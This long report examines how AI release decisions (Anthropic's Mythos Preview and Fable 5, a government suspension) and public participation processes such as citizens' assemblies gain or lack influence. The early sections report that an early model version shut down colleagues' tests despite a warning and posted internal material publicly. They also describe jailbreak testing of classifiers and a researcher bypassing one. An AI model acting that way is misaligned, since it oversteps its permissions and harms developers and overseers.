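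A developer can restrict a model to chosen organisations. In a general release, it offers the model to everyone but keeps it on computers it controls. In an open-weight release, it publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, for anyone to download.

| Stage | Time taken | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Review before wide internal use | 24 hours | Anthropic's staff and research leaders |
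| Internal use and outside testing | Six weeks, to 7 April | Staff, government and private testers, early partners |
| Restricted release, while staff built safeguards | Nine weeks, to 9 June | Partner organisations, testers, US and UK officials |
| General release | Three days, to 12 June | Users, and researchers at Amazon |
| Suspension | 19 days, to 1 July | US officials, Anthropic, Amazon and other partners |

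### Testing inside the company

Anthropic used to let its staff use a new model as soon as routine tests looked satisfactory. Mythos Preview seemed so capable during training that the company added a 24-hour review, according to its *System Card* (2026), a public report on the model's abilities and risks. Specialists ran about a dozen sets of tests, and research leaders considered their recommendation before wider internal use began on 24 February.

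The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only when staff used the model for real work. In one incident, an early version shut down other staff members' tests despite a warning to be careful. In another, an early version posted internal technical material on a public website. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions, and acknowledges it did not know how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them. It had also shared early versions with some outside pilot users. A model can therefore cause harm before its developer decides whether to release it.

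### The safety policy and its thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It sets capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards. For Mythos Preview, the company assessed whether the model might help people make known chemical or biological weapons, help them make new ones, sabotage important work, or greatly speed up research in sensitive fields such as AI itself. Under the policy, specialist staff write up the evidence and ask colleagues for comments. The Responsible Scaling Officer then makes the final decision on how the model changes the company's assessment of risk. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low.

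Hacking was not one of the four dangers, and Anthropic states that the policy did not require it to restrict the model. The most important part of the decision was therefore a judgement outside the written policy, and the system card's section on the release decision does not identify who made it. Anthropic was more cautious than the policy required, but a less cautious management could apparently have released the model to everyone without breaking the policy, and critics would have had no promise to hold it to.

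GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic may justify going ahead partly on the grounds that its model adds little to existing risk. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must approve any decision justified this way. On 29 April, Anthropic also let the trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers, according to the company's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The public does not choose the trustees.

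Anthropic can also change the thresholds. In April, the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered any model that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support. The company noted that, read very literally, this already described Mythos Preview and many other models, and said it would probably revise the wording. On 26 May, it changed the threshold to require that a model be able to replace scarce human experts.

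Two weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models reported that the new model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers but fell short of the revised threshold. The company said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. The new wording may describe the danger better, and Anthropic added biology safeguards to the public version, but the company had changed the threshold shortly before it had to judge a model that came close to it.

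### Choosing who gets the model first

On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which let organisations that maintain important software use Mythos Preview to find and fix security flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations got access.

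Anthropic limited access to the model mainly to give defenders time to repair some of the flaws it had found before attackers had equally good tools. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and the company expected other developers to build similar models before long. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted this argument. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, predicted "chaos" if anyone with a credit card could use the model.

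The same reasoning supports some secrecy, because a public description of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. For many flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that will later let others check what it knew at the time, and promised to give details once the flaws were repaired. It also cuts information about its training methods and partners from its public risk reports. These cuts protect the company's commercial interests as well as the public, so outsiders have more reason to question them. Anthropic asks the reviewers of its risk reports to comment on whether the cuts are appropriate.

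The Institute for Human Rights and Business argued in April 2026 that restricted release concentrates power. The list of partners gives this criticism some support. All 11 have their headquarters in the United States, and several are among the world's largest companies. They gained early access to a stronger model and to knowledge of weaknesses in software that other people depend on. Anthropic chose the partners, and other software makers had no vote.

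Choosing large firms also had a practical advantage, since a fix by Apple or Microsoft can protect people in every country, though only if they install it. A clinic whose old equipment no longer receives updates gains little from Microsoft's access to the model, and might prefer the general release to come as late as possible. Glasswing gave users like this clinic no formal way to express that preference.

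Small software maintainers received more attention. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source organisations, offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and invited maintainers to apply for access. This help matters because a volunteer who receives a long list of new flaws has to repair them. But the company decided how much help to offer and how quickly to search for flaws, so maintainers received help more than they took part in the decision.

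TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that access later grew to several hundred organisations worldwide. In October Anthropic moved to three tiers of access that qualified security professionals could apply for. This helps defenders whom the company had not thought to invite, but there is still no tier open to people who only depend on vulnerable software.

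### From restricted to general release

When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it said it wanted to eventually offer models of this class to everyone, once it had better safeguards. On 9 June, it released two versions of a new model. The existing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, and the public got Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company would deploy Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government.

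Fable 5's main new safeguards were classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. If a classifier detected a request about hacking, an older and weaker model answered instead. The same happened with most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says this affected less than 5 per cent of sessions.

Outside testers tried to defeat these safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours, an external programme that rewarded people for finding weaknesses produced no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic released the model anyway, arguing that nobody can rule out such techniques completely and that it could make them slow and expensive enough to catch. That may be right, but the testers'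 role was limited to supplying evidence, and the company decided how much risk was acceptable.

A company representative told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic also wanted to make the model generally available safely "as soon as we could", and accepted that it would block some harmless requests at first. In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the hacking safeguards. According to TechCentral.ie, it was also preparing for a possible stock market listing. That gave it a financial reason not to wait, though there is no direct evidence that this affected the launch date.

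Users had more influence on the safeguards after launch, because they could see which harmless requests the classifiers blocked. Many complained that the rules were too broad. In August Anthropic changed the biology safeguards. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. Anthropic had planned to narrow the safeguards from the start, so the complaints may have affected the timing of the change more than its direction.

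### The government's order

Kahn (2026) reported that on 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model. The order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it cut off access for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not give specific details of the security concern. The company later learned more about a report in which Amazon's researchers had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Amazon, whose finding interrupted the general release, was one of the firms Anthropic had chosen as Glasswing partners.

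Anthropic objected that the finding was too minor to justify withdrawing a product, and that weaker models could identify the same flaws. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It said this order met none of those conditions. The government's side is harder to judge because most of the public details come from Anthropic.

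The order had a much clearer effect than any public survey on AI has had. The models became unavailable within hours. To restore access, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promises the government expanded early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that officials can test them before a broad release. Officials approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

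Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce". The Commerce Department reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). This gives officials leverage over later releases too. They may use it to protect the public, but customers abroad, the order's direct target, cannot vote for them.

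### Other developers and models that nobody can recall

OpenAI faced similar pressure when the US government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A restricted release is therefore not always the developer's idea, and the choice of recipients may reflect a government's priorities as well as a company's.

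An open-weight developer has fewer options. Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 because the model ran on computers that it or its cloud partners controlled. An open-weight developer cannot retrieve a model's weights once people have downloaded them, and users can remove many of the safeguards. The developer can still release a model in stages, as OpenAI did in 2019 with its text generator GPT-2. It published progressively larger versions over nine months, ending with the complete weights. None of these releases could be undone, but the delay gave researchers time to look for misuse.

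Open-weight models also weaken the case for restricting others. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. Moonshot has published the weights of several Kimi models. Restricting a model achieves little if a freely available one can do the same work. This argument does not apply to abilities that only the restricted model has, and Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of such abilities.

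A developer can also keep a model for its own staff, but that does not make the model safe. The most serious incidents with early versions of Mythos Preview happened while Anthropic was testing and using them internally. If companies keep their best models for themselves, the public may still bear some of the risk but have no release to comment on.

### Where outside views could still alter the decision

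The first opportunity comes before a model exists, when Anthropic revises its safety policy. On 2 April the company clarified two passages because readers had found them unclear. The edits were minor, but they show that the company acts on some outside comments. People who want a threshold for hacking, or a longer review before internal use, could press for it at this stage without secret information about a particular model.

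During the six weeks of internal use, only staff, testers and early partners knew enough about Mythos Preview to challenge Anthropic's plans. An outside tester who found a serious problem could have led the company to delay or restrict the model further. Affected people could have had similar influence only if Anthropic had told them about the model early or included them among its confidential advisers.

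The nine weeks between the two releases were the best time to involve a wider group. Anthropic had published its assessment of Mythos Preview and said it aimed for a general release, but had not yet made one. Software maintainers could have said how much time they needed for repairs, and hospitals which systems they could not update. Their answers might have changed the release date, the safeguards or the list of organisations with early access.

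After a general release, the developer can still tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June. But by then people may already have misused it, and paying customers will resist losing it. Outside views can affect an open-weight model only if they reach the developer before it publishes the weights.

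## What separates the cases that changed a decision from those that did not

In June 2026 a US government order took a newly released AI model offline within hours, while the people who answered OpenAI's survey cannot tell whether their answers changed anything. Power over the decision-maker seems to explain this difference, but it does not explain every case. Ireland's citizens' assembly had no power of its own, yet its advice on abortion seems to have shaped the law, while the government never answered its advice on referendums.

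### The cases side by side

The table leaves out Snohomish County, whose council has not yet acted on its assembly's recommendations.

| Case | Leverage | When people entered | Promise beforehand | Duty to respond | Who took part | Monitoring afterwards | Change obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles arena district | Union allies, threat to sue | Before city approval | None | None | 29 groups, about 300 neighbours | Reports missing for years | Money for housing and parks, same basic design |
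| Atlantic Yards, Brooklyn | Little | Before state approval | None | None | Eight groups the developer chose | No monitor | Stricter housing terms, many homes late |
| Detroit's ordinance | Little | Before the council vote | A negotiation | Yes | Nine residents, seven picked by the city | Progress reports, no fines | Jobs and housing commitments, effect unknown |
| Lancaster data centres | Little | After the zoning ruling | None | None | City officials | Noise tests, clean-energy reports | Noise limit and money |
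| East Vincent data centre | Supervisors could refuse | Before the decision | None | None known | Organised opponents | Not applicable | Refusal, appeal expected |
| US impact statements before 2025 | Lawsuits and delay | Scoping, then the draft | None on the outcome | Yes | Anyone who wrote | Courts, if someone sued | Changed alternatives and mitigation |
| Irish assembly: abortion | A mass movement and a vote the government needed | Before the government had a proposal | A special committee | Yes | 99 citizens, no campaigners | Parliamentary committee | Probably a more liberal law |
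| Irish assembly: referendums | None | Before the government had a proposal | A response | Yes, ignored | The same assembly | None known | None |
| French climate convention | Bad publicity | Before the bill | "Without filter" | None in law | 150 citizens | Press and campaigners | 48 recommendations changed a decision |
| Berlin climate assembly | Little | During a policy review | "Comply or explain" | Yes | Randomly selected residents | Official replies | Two recommendations changed a decision |
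| OpenAI's survey | None | After the rules were in use | None | None | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | None by participants | Some new rules, cause uncertain |
| Return of GPT-4o | Cancelled subscriptions | After the withdrawal | None | None | Users who liked the model | Users could see the result | Six more months for paying users |

A duty to respond does not distinguish the successes from the failures. Ireland's government ignored its duty, and Berlin's said it had taken up nearly all the recommendations, though few of them had changed anything. US agencies had a similar duty and reported many changes, but people could sue them over a poor answer.

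Timing affected what people could still ask for. Lancaster negotiated after its zoning officer had found the data centres lawful, so it bargained over noise and money. In East Vincent, opponents acted before the supervisors had decided, and won a refusal. GPT-4o's users protested after the decision and still won, because OpenAI could easily reverse it.

These 12 cases differ in too many ways to test an explanation, and researchers and journalists chose to write about them because they were interesting. Studies of many ordinary cases are a better test.

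### Which proposals Spanish towns carried out

Font, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Cherry-picking participation*, followed proposals from 39 participatory processes in 25 Spanish municipalities. The processes took place between 2007 and 2011 and included participatory budgets, citizen advisory councils and strategic plans. The researchers sampled up to 20 proposals from each process, 611 in all, and used documents and 162 interviews to find out what had happened to them by 2014. They dropped 40 proposals because important informants contradicted each other about them.

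Of the remaining 571 proposals, 555 had a known outcome. The towns fully implemented 36 per cent of these, partly implemented or modified 32 per cent, and rejected 32 per cent. The researchers then estimated how much each feature of a proposal or process affected the proposal's chances of being implemented, holding the other features constant.

| Feature | Chance of full implementation with it | Without it |
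|---|---|---|
| Strong support from both governing politicians and civil servants | 46% | 17% |
| Low cost (compared with high cost) | 49% | 24% |
| Outside funding | 49% | 31% |
| Fits existing policy | 42% | 26% |
| Comes from a participatory budget | 51% | 30% |
| Process had facilitators, consultants and good information (compared with none of these) | 45% | 24% |

Officials' support made the largest difference. Without it, the chance that a proposal was rejected outright rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The town's size, wealth and experience of participation had no measurable effect. Font and colleagues conclude that towns cherry-pick proposals, and that many of the successful ones would probably have gone ahead anyway. Proposals that towns carried out despite weak support inside the town hall are the most likely to show real influence.

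The estimated overall adoption rate may be too high. Font and colleagues note that the worst-run processes leave few records and so rarely entered their sample, that many informants worked for the towns, and that most proposals were modest. The estimated effect of officials' support may also be too large. The researchers collected their information at least three years after each process, by which time some people may have wrongly remembered supporting whatever the town ended up building.

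Participatory budgets did well, but officials elsewhere were selective. Towns usually set the money aside in advance, and residents often help oversee the spending. Font and colleagues suggest that officials cherry-pick less when someone is watching, though they did not test this.

### Three hundred environmental decisions

A research group led by Jens Newig of Leuphana University in Germany scored about 300 published case studies of environmental decisions. Three researchers read about each case and scored it separately, and the group averaged their scores. They rated how widely the process represented different groups, how intensively people communicated, and how much power participants had over the decision. They also rated the decision itself from −4, the worst possible result for the environment, to 4, the best. A plan to free a short stretch of London's River Brent from its concrete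 channel scored 2.6.

*Pathways to Implementation* (Jager and colleagues, 2020) used these scores to trace how participation might lead to better decisions and better implementation. Stronger participation generally went with higher environmental standards, particularly where people communicated intensively and had some power to decide. Two changes seemed to link participation with these results. Participants moved closer together in their views and became more capable of acting on the problem.

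Rose, Newig and Jager (2025), in *Does participatory governance help address long-term environmental problems?*, divided 303 of the cases by how long the environmental harm would last, from a permit for a polluting factory near the short end to a nuclear waste site at the long end. For long-term problems, deliberation, meaning reasoned discussion in which people learn from one another, was the feature of participation most closely linked to a good result. A typical (one standard deviation) increase in deliberation went with a score 0.53 points higher. For short-term problems the increase was only 0.20 points, and who took part mattered more. Standards tended to be higher when conservation interests were strongly represented and lower when economic interests were.

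Rose and colleagues take this to mean that argument decides long-term questions and interests decide short-term ones. Their figures support this reading only weakly. Given their reported margins of error, a gap as large as the one between 0.53 and 0.20 would arise by chance about one time in nine even if deliberation mattered equally for both kinds of problem.

A good environmental score also doesn't mean that participants influenced the decision. If residents wanted a new road and an agency protected a marsh instead, the case would still score well. The scores in Rose and colleagues also don't show whether anyone carried out the decision.

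Whether the agency in charge had chosen its process for the sake of the environment predicted the outcome in every version of the analysis, which closely resembles the Spanish findings. Decisions about possible harm from a new project scored 0.55 to 0.77 points lower than decisions about existing problems. Rose and colleagues suggest this may be because many of the new-project decisions were on permit applications, and approving a permit tends to harm the environment.

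### The same design under different politics

Political circumstances may determine which design works. Pfeffer and Newig's *Political embedding of climate assemblies* (2025) explores this with a thought experiment about four governments, each with a different obstacle to stronger climate policy.

If a government wants to act on climate change but fears a public backlash, the responsible ministry can set up an assembly and invite likely opponents, such as farmers, to make their case. A ministry caught between business and environmental groups can also set up the assembly itself and present the members as an independent jury. If two coalition partners disagree, they need to commission the assembly together, because one that belongs to either partner will look like a party project. A government with no interest in climate action is unlikely to hold an assembly at all. The opposition or a group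 of citizens would need a legal right to start one, or the law could require one automatically, for instance when the country misses a climate target.

Publicity would also affect each case differently. It is essential with the government that doesn't want to act, because only public pressure can move it. In the divided coalition, publicity could push the parties towards a deal or make each of them more afraid to back down. It may be unnecessary with the ministry between rival lobbies.

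This argument is about what is plausible, and a real government can face several of these obstacles at once. But it fits Austria, where conservatives in the coalition came to regard the climate assembly as a Green project. It is also compatible with the Spanish study, which found no effect from a town's wealth or size but did not measure conflicts between parties. Pfeffer and Newig add that many other design features, such as a fair process and a commitment to respond, matter in any setting.

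### Leverage, political will and the quality of the process

If leverage explains influence, people should have more influence when a decision-maker stands to lose more by ignoring them. OpenAI's decisions about GPT-4o fit this pattern. It brought the model back when customers threatened to leave, then retired it despite a second protest once few people still used it. US environmental reviews also fit, since the Department of the Interior skipped some draft statements soon after it was allowed to.

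But people do not always use the leverage they have. The Los Angeles coalition could sue, yet for more than a decade nobody seems to have demanded the missing wage reports. New York State chose not to collect the penalties for delayed homes in Brooklyn. In Ireland, the topic of fixed-term parliaments probably reached the assembly's agenda through a group whose votes the government needed, but it still got no response.

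Political will, by contrast, predicts that decision-makers will adopt what they already like and seldom abandon a plan. The Spanish results fit this well, as do the six climate assemblies, none of which stopped a government plan. *Citizen participation in climate politics* (Griessler, Alonso Raposo and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that assemblies started by political authorities are more likely to have a political impact, whereas officials may see a grassroots assembly as unwanted interference. Political will does not explain why Urbana's council reversed its own zoning change, or why OpenAI reversed its withdrawal of GPT-4o.

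Political will also predicts whether officials adopt recommendations better than it predicts whether the recommendations changed the decision, because a willing official might have done the same thing without the public's advice. The Polish city of Gdansk held citizens' assemblies in 2016 and 2017, and its president said he would treat their recommendations as binding. According to *Understanding the policy impact of Citizens’ Assemblies*, the city carried out about 75 per cent of them. But it acted on at least 11 per cent for other reasons, such as national law or pressure from interest groups, and it had planned or begun some before the assemblies met. Nobody monitored the results, and people involved said the city had used the assemblies to legitimise its existing plans.

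Assemblies have had the clearest effects when somebody in power wanted a change but could not easily get it alone, and the assembly strengthened their side of an existing dispute. France's ecology ministry used the convention to win arguments with the economy ministry, and Brussels officials used their citizens' panel against opponents of a transport plan. Ireland's assembly gave politicians the confidence to support a liberal abortion law.

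Better-run processes tend to have more influence, but quality is not decisive. Spanish towns carried out more proposals from processes with facilitators, consultants and good information, and the environmental cases link deliberation with better decisions. But Scotland's sophisticated climate assembly changed no decisions, and Ireland's assembly had the same chair and selection method for the topics that succeeded and those that failed. Quality may also partly reflect political will, because an authority that pays for skilled facilitators probably intends to listen.

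Political will best predicts which recommendations a decision-maker adopts, and leverage best explains the changes a decision-maker did not want. Quality probably helps a willing government use the advice, as the French convention's detailed proposals suggest, but the evidence that it has an effect of its own is weaker.

### Who has leverage

If influence depends on leverage, participation will tend to favour people who are already organised or wealthy. In US rule-making, public interest lawyers had more success than tribal governments and local environmental justice groups. OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying customers.

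Random selection only partly corrects this. Supporters of citizens' assemblies point out that a cleaner is as likely to be invited as a company director, but people can decline, and a small affected group may get no seat at all. Randomly selected members also lack leverage, because they have no organisation behind them and usually go home when the meetings end, while interest groups can keep lobbying ministers. Members of the French convention had this problem when they tried to defend their proposals.

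People without leverage can sometimes get it from allies or from the law. Residents near the Los Angeles arena gained it from trade unions, but had to narrow their demands. Detroit's law provides some by compelling developers to negotiate. Pfeffer and Newig mention connecting assemblies to referendums, or giving them a veto or the power to decide. These changes would make an assembly harder to ignore, but would also give lobbyists more reason to influence its members and politicians more reason to control the question it considers.

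### Gaps in the evidence

Researchers can rarely compare a decision with a similar one made without participation. In the Los Angeles study, the comparison was one neighbouring apartment building, and in Anthropic's experiment it was a second model trained on the company's own rules. The Spanish study has no such comparison, because it includes only proposals that came from participation. The environmental database includes processes with little participation, but agencies chose how much to allow, and those that invited more may have differed in other ways. Challies, Newig and colleagues observed that researchers had paid little attention to whether the results of participation inform policy and get implemented.

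Much of the information also comes from people with a stake in the answer. Griessler and colleagues found 74 European climate assemblies but independent expert evaluations of only a few, and the assemblies' own reports tended to focus more on recommendations than on how the process worked. People Powered's *Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies* summarises 66 studies in 19 largely favourable findings, partly to help readers advocate for assemblies. At least three studies support each finding, but readers cannot tell from that how many others found no effect.

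Finally, most of the cases come from rich democracies, the only countries the environmental database covers. Font and colleagues warn that even Scandinavian and English-speaking countries may differ from Spain. Residents who cannot sue an agency or vote out a council would lack several kinds of leverage listed in the table.

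## Whether participation makes decisions more accepted

Critics who call participation window-dressing usually assume that an authority meets less resistance once it has consulted people. Researchers have tested this, mostly by having people read about a decision and varying the description of how it was made. An assembly might persuade people to support the policy itself, or only convince them that the government decided fairly. There is little evidence that assemblies are especially persuasive. They can make a decision seem fairer, but mainly when the government follows their advice.

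### Winning support for the policy itself

Members of a citizens' assembly aren't running for office or selling anything, so the public might trust them more than a minister. Ársælsson, Gastil and Pfeffer tested this in a study of carbon taxes that forms part of Pfeffer's dissertation. They ran three survey experiments in the United States and one in Germany between 2021 and 2024, with up to 6,000 respondents. Some respondents read an endorsement of the tax from a citizens' assembly. Others read one from the government, an environmental group or, in the later experiments, scientists. A control group read only the key facts about the tax.

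When the tax would cost a household about $50 a month, an endorsement from any source raised support. The assembly's endorsement raised it no more than the government's or the environmental group's, and the scientists' had the largest average effect. In the 2024 study, where high earners would pay the tax and poorer households would benefit, endorsements increased both support and opposition, so the two effects cancelled out.

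Respondents considered the government the least credible source, but its endorsement persuaded them about as much as the assembly's did. Pfeffer infers that people respond more to the arguments than to who makes them, at least on a tax they would have to pay.

Assemblies may also be less persuasive because they are unfamiliar. Pfeffer, Ársælsson and Gastil therefore tested in five survey experiments whether it helped to tell people why they should trust the source, for instance because it was impartial or had heard from scientists in several disciplines. This worked most reliably for assemblies, but the effects were generally no larger than 0.16 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the range of opinion to about the 56th percentile. A government that only wants to persuade people could probably do better by asking scientists to speak for the policy, which would cost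 far less than a national assembly.

*Climate change assemblies as spaces for the potential mitigation of climate policy misperceptions* (Suiter, Saude and McNally, 2025) found even weaker results among 5,556 people in France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland. Respondents read one of three descriptions of an invented climate assembly, or nothing if they were in the control group. The simplest description was of a cross-section of society talking in small groups. The second added that members had heard from scientists, and the third also said that anyone could watch online and send in questions. Before and after, everyone rated two statements from 0 to 10. One said that climate policies do harm, and the other that they are ineffective and technology will solve the problem.

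None of the descriptions changed people's views on whether climate policies do harm. The one that mentioned online participation made people slightly less inclined to call the policies ineffective, a shift of 0.12 on an index of change that runs from −5 to 5. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. People who doubted climate science slightly changed their views on whether the policies are ineffective after reading the simplest description.

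The invented assembly had concluded that many arguments for delaying climate action were motivated by money and profit, and the text did not mention any policy the assembly wanted. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reading about an assembly does little to correct people's beliefs, but weaker evidence on whether they would accept a decision that followed an assembly's advice.

### Accepting a decision one dislikes

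Political scientists call it loser's consent when people accept a decision they opposed. One test of this used a real assembly, Luxembourg's Klima Biergerrot of 2022, in which 100 people who lived or worked in the country made 56 recommendations on climate policy. For *When climate assemblies call for stringent climate mitigation policies* (2025), Paulis, Pilet and colleagues surveyed 1,777 people in November 2022 about five of the stricter recommendations, such as lower speed limits and fewer livestock. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed with each proposal and how acceptable it would be for the authorities to carry it out. Acceptability averaged only 4.0.

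Agreement with the proposals explained most of the differences in how acceptable people found them. Each extra point of agreement was associated with 0.88 points more acceptance. Across the whole sample, opinions about the fairness and quality of citizens' assemblies made no significant difference. But people who disliked the proposals were more willing to accept them if they thought well of assemblies. This is a correlation. People who think well of assemblies may be readier to accept public decisions in general, although Paulis and colleagues adjusted for satisfaction with democracy and several other attitudes.

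In an Irish experiment with 1,309 people, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022, *Scaling Up?*) avoided this problem by choosing at random who would read about an assembly. They first asked respondents for their view on a policy, then described a fictitious decision that went against that view, made either by parliament or by voters in a referendum. In some versions, an assembly had considered the question beforehand.

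Involving an assembly made the process seem fairer and the unwelcome decision easier to accept, but largely when the decision followed the assembly's advice. When the decision went against that advice, it made no difference whether politicians or voters had overruled the assembly. The gains came mainly from people with little trust in politics, who are often the people a government most needs to reach.

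The design makes it harder to explain why overruling an assembly removed most of the benefit. Every respondent was on the losing side, so an assembly whose advice was followed had disagreed with them, and one that was overruled had agreed with them. Respondents in the overruled case therefore had a grievance of their own as well as one about how the assembly was treated.

Acceptance also depends on who takes part. *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, an experiment with 1,308 people, found that an assembly could make a decision seem considerably more legitimate, but that a biased membership reduced this gain and a large enough bias removed it. Real assemblies can end up biased because people can decline the invitation. Opponents of abortion reform, for instance, seem to have been less likely to join Ireland's assembly.

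A Belgian experiment on regulation, the closest of these studies to a US comment period, had similar results. *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision-making* found that consultations open to everyone were no "miracle solution" for making a decision seem legitimate. Citizens thought an advisory committee of only businesses was no better than no consultation, and company leaders thought the same of a committee of only citizens' groups. Committees that included both groups had the most potential to satisfy everyone.

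### What happens when a government ignores the advice

*Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) compared government decisions made with and without advice from a citizens' assembly. The study surveyed 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, in the summer of 2020. Some read a newspaper-style article in which 50 randomly chosen citizens recommended two ways to spend €10 million on transport. The article said the government did not have to follow the advice, then reported that it had adopted both, one or neither of the measures. Other respondents read that the government had discussed the matter internally and chosen two measures itself.

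The table gives the difference from a government that decided alone, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Respondents' opinion | Government adopted both recommendations | Government adopted neither |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the process | +0.64 | −0.64 |
| Willingness to accept the decision | +0.45 | −0.53 |
| Trust in the government on transport | +0.20 | −0.26 |
| Trust in the government generally | No clear change | −0.24 |

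Ignoring an assembly's recommendations therefore hurt the government at least as much as following them helped. Adopting only one of the two recommendations also seemed to leave the government worse off than not consulting an assembly at all, by 0.15 to 0.32 points. The sample had too many older, male and highly educated people to represent Flanders, and about a third of the respondents did not take in the article as intended. But the researchers assigned the articles at random, so the differences between the groups are still informative.

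Governments often adopt only part of an assembly's advice. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite OECD data in which governments carried out all the recommendations of about four assemblies in ten, some of the recommendations of five, and none of those of one. If the Belgian effects applied to these cases, the average change in people's willingness to accept decisions would be close to zero, between −0.03 and +0.05 points. In the Spanish study of local participation, towns carried out the full list of recommendations in about one process in ten and part of it in about eight in ten. By the same calculation, average willingness would fall by 0.13 to 0.26 points. These estimates are rough, because a real assembly may make dozens of recommendations and few people will keep track of how many are carried out.

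Van Dijk and Lefevere attribute the damage to a "frustration effect", in which asking for advice raises expectations that the government then disappoints. They describe an earlier experiment by Hibbing and Theiss-Morse in which one person divided $20 and kept $17. Recipients who had been able to speak beforehand thought the division was less fair than other recipients did, although all of them received $3.

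Goovaerts, De Fine Licht and Marien describe two more Belgian survey experiments, on climate and safety policy, in *Decision Acceptance in Times of Participatory Political Decision-Making*. According to Pfeffer's summary of their 2025 finding, trust in the political system rose when politicians honoured an assembly's recommendations and fell when they did not. Goovaerts and colleagues argue that politicians can limit the loss of trust by publicly explaining why they decided differently. They cite earlier research in which such explanations made even people on the losing side of a decision more willing to accept it.

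Even a purely selfish organiser should therefore not hold an assembly without intending to act on it. An organiser willing to act on only part of a problem would do better to ask only about that part and say in advance which options are closed. But the experiments also suggest that a cynical government could gain the same approval without changing its plans, by asking a question to which it expects a welcome answer. Respondents in Flanders learned whether the decision matched the advice, but not what the government had planned beforehand.

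### When the public misjudges an assembly's influence

People can react only to the influence they believe an assembly had. The French climate convention is widely seen as a failure, although it had far more influence than the other assemblies in Pfeffer's comparison. Germann and colleagues cite it as an assembly whose recommendations were not honoured. Macron's "without filter" promise had raised expectations much higher than the article in the Flemish experiment did, which may be why the diluted measures disappointed so many people.

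Pfeffer sees a possible dilemma, because the public anger that made ministers adopt more of the proposals also damaged the convention's reputation. That damage may be acceptable to a campaigner who wants results but not to a government that wants trust. Pfeffer warns against generalising from France, whose confrontational political culture may make it an exception.

People who haven't heard of an assembly won't feel this kind of anger at the government, but the assembly can't make them more accepting of the decision either. Suiter and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which more than 40 per cent of Germans had never heard of citizens' assemblies. In survey experiments, every respondent is given a description, so the results probably overstate how much an ordinary assembly affects the public, whether the effect is good or bad.

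Taking part in an assembly does not reliably increase members' confidence in politics. In Lisbon, where the organisers chose participants at random, two full days of discussion strengthened members' belief that government responds to people like them, according to *The Effects of Participating in Government-Led Citizens' Assemblies*. *The Good Council* (2025), a field experiment in an Austrian assembly on wealth inequality, found that members learned a lot about the distribution of wealth but felt no more able to influence politics.

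### When greater acceptance is a good thing

The case for legitimation is that almost every decision leaves some people living under a rule they opposed, and a fair process gives them a reason to comply. Germann and colleagues point out that a government can also secure compliance with rewards and punishments, but that this can be expensive and morally questionable. For example, a region that needs a waste incinerator has to put it somewhere, and the neighbours of any site are likely to object. If an assembly has visited the sites, heard the neighbours and compared the alternatives, neighbours who accept the result have been treated better than neighbours who give up because they cannot afford a lawyer. Permanent resistance can also harm other people, because the incinerator may end up wherever people are least able to fight it.

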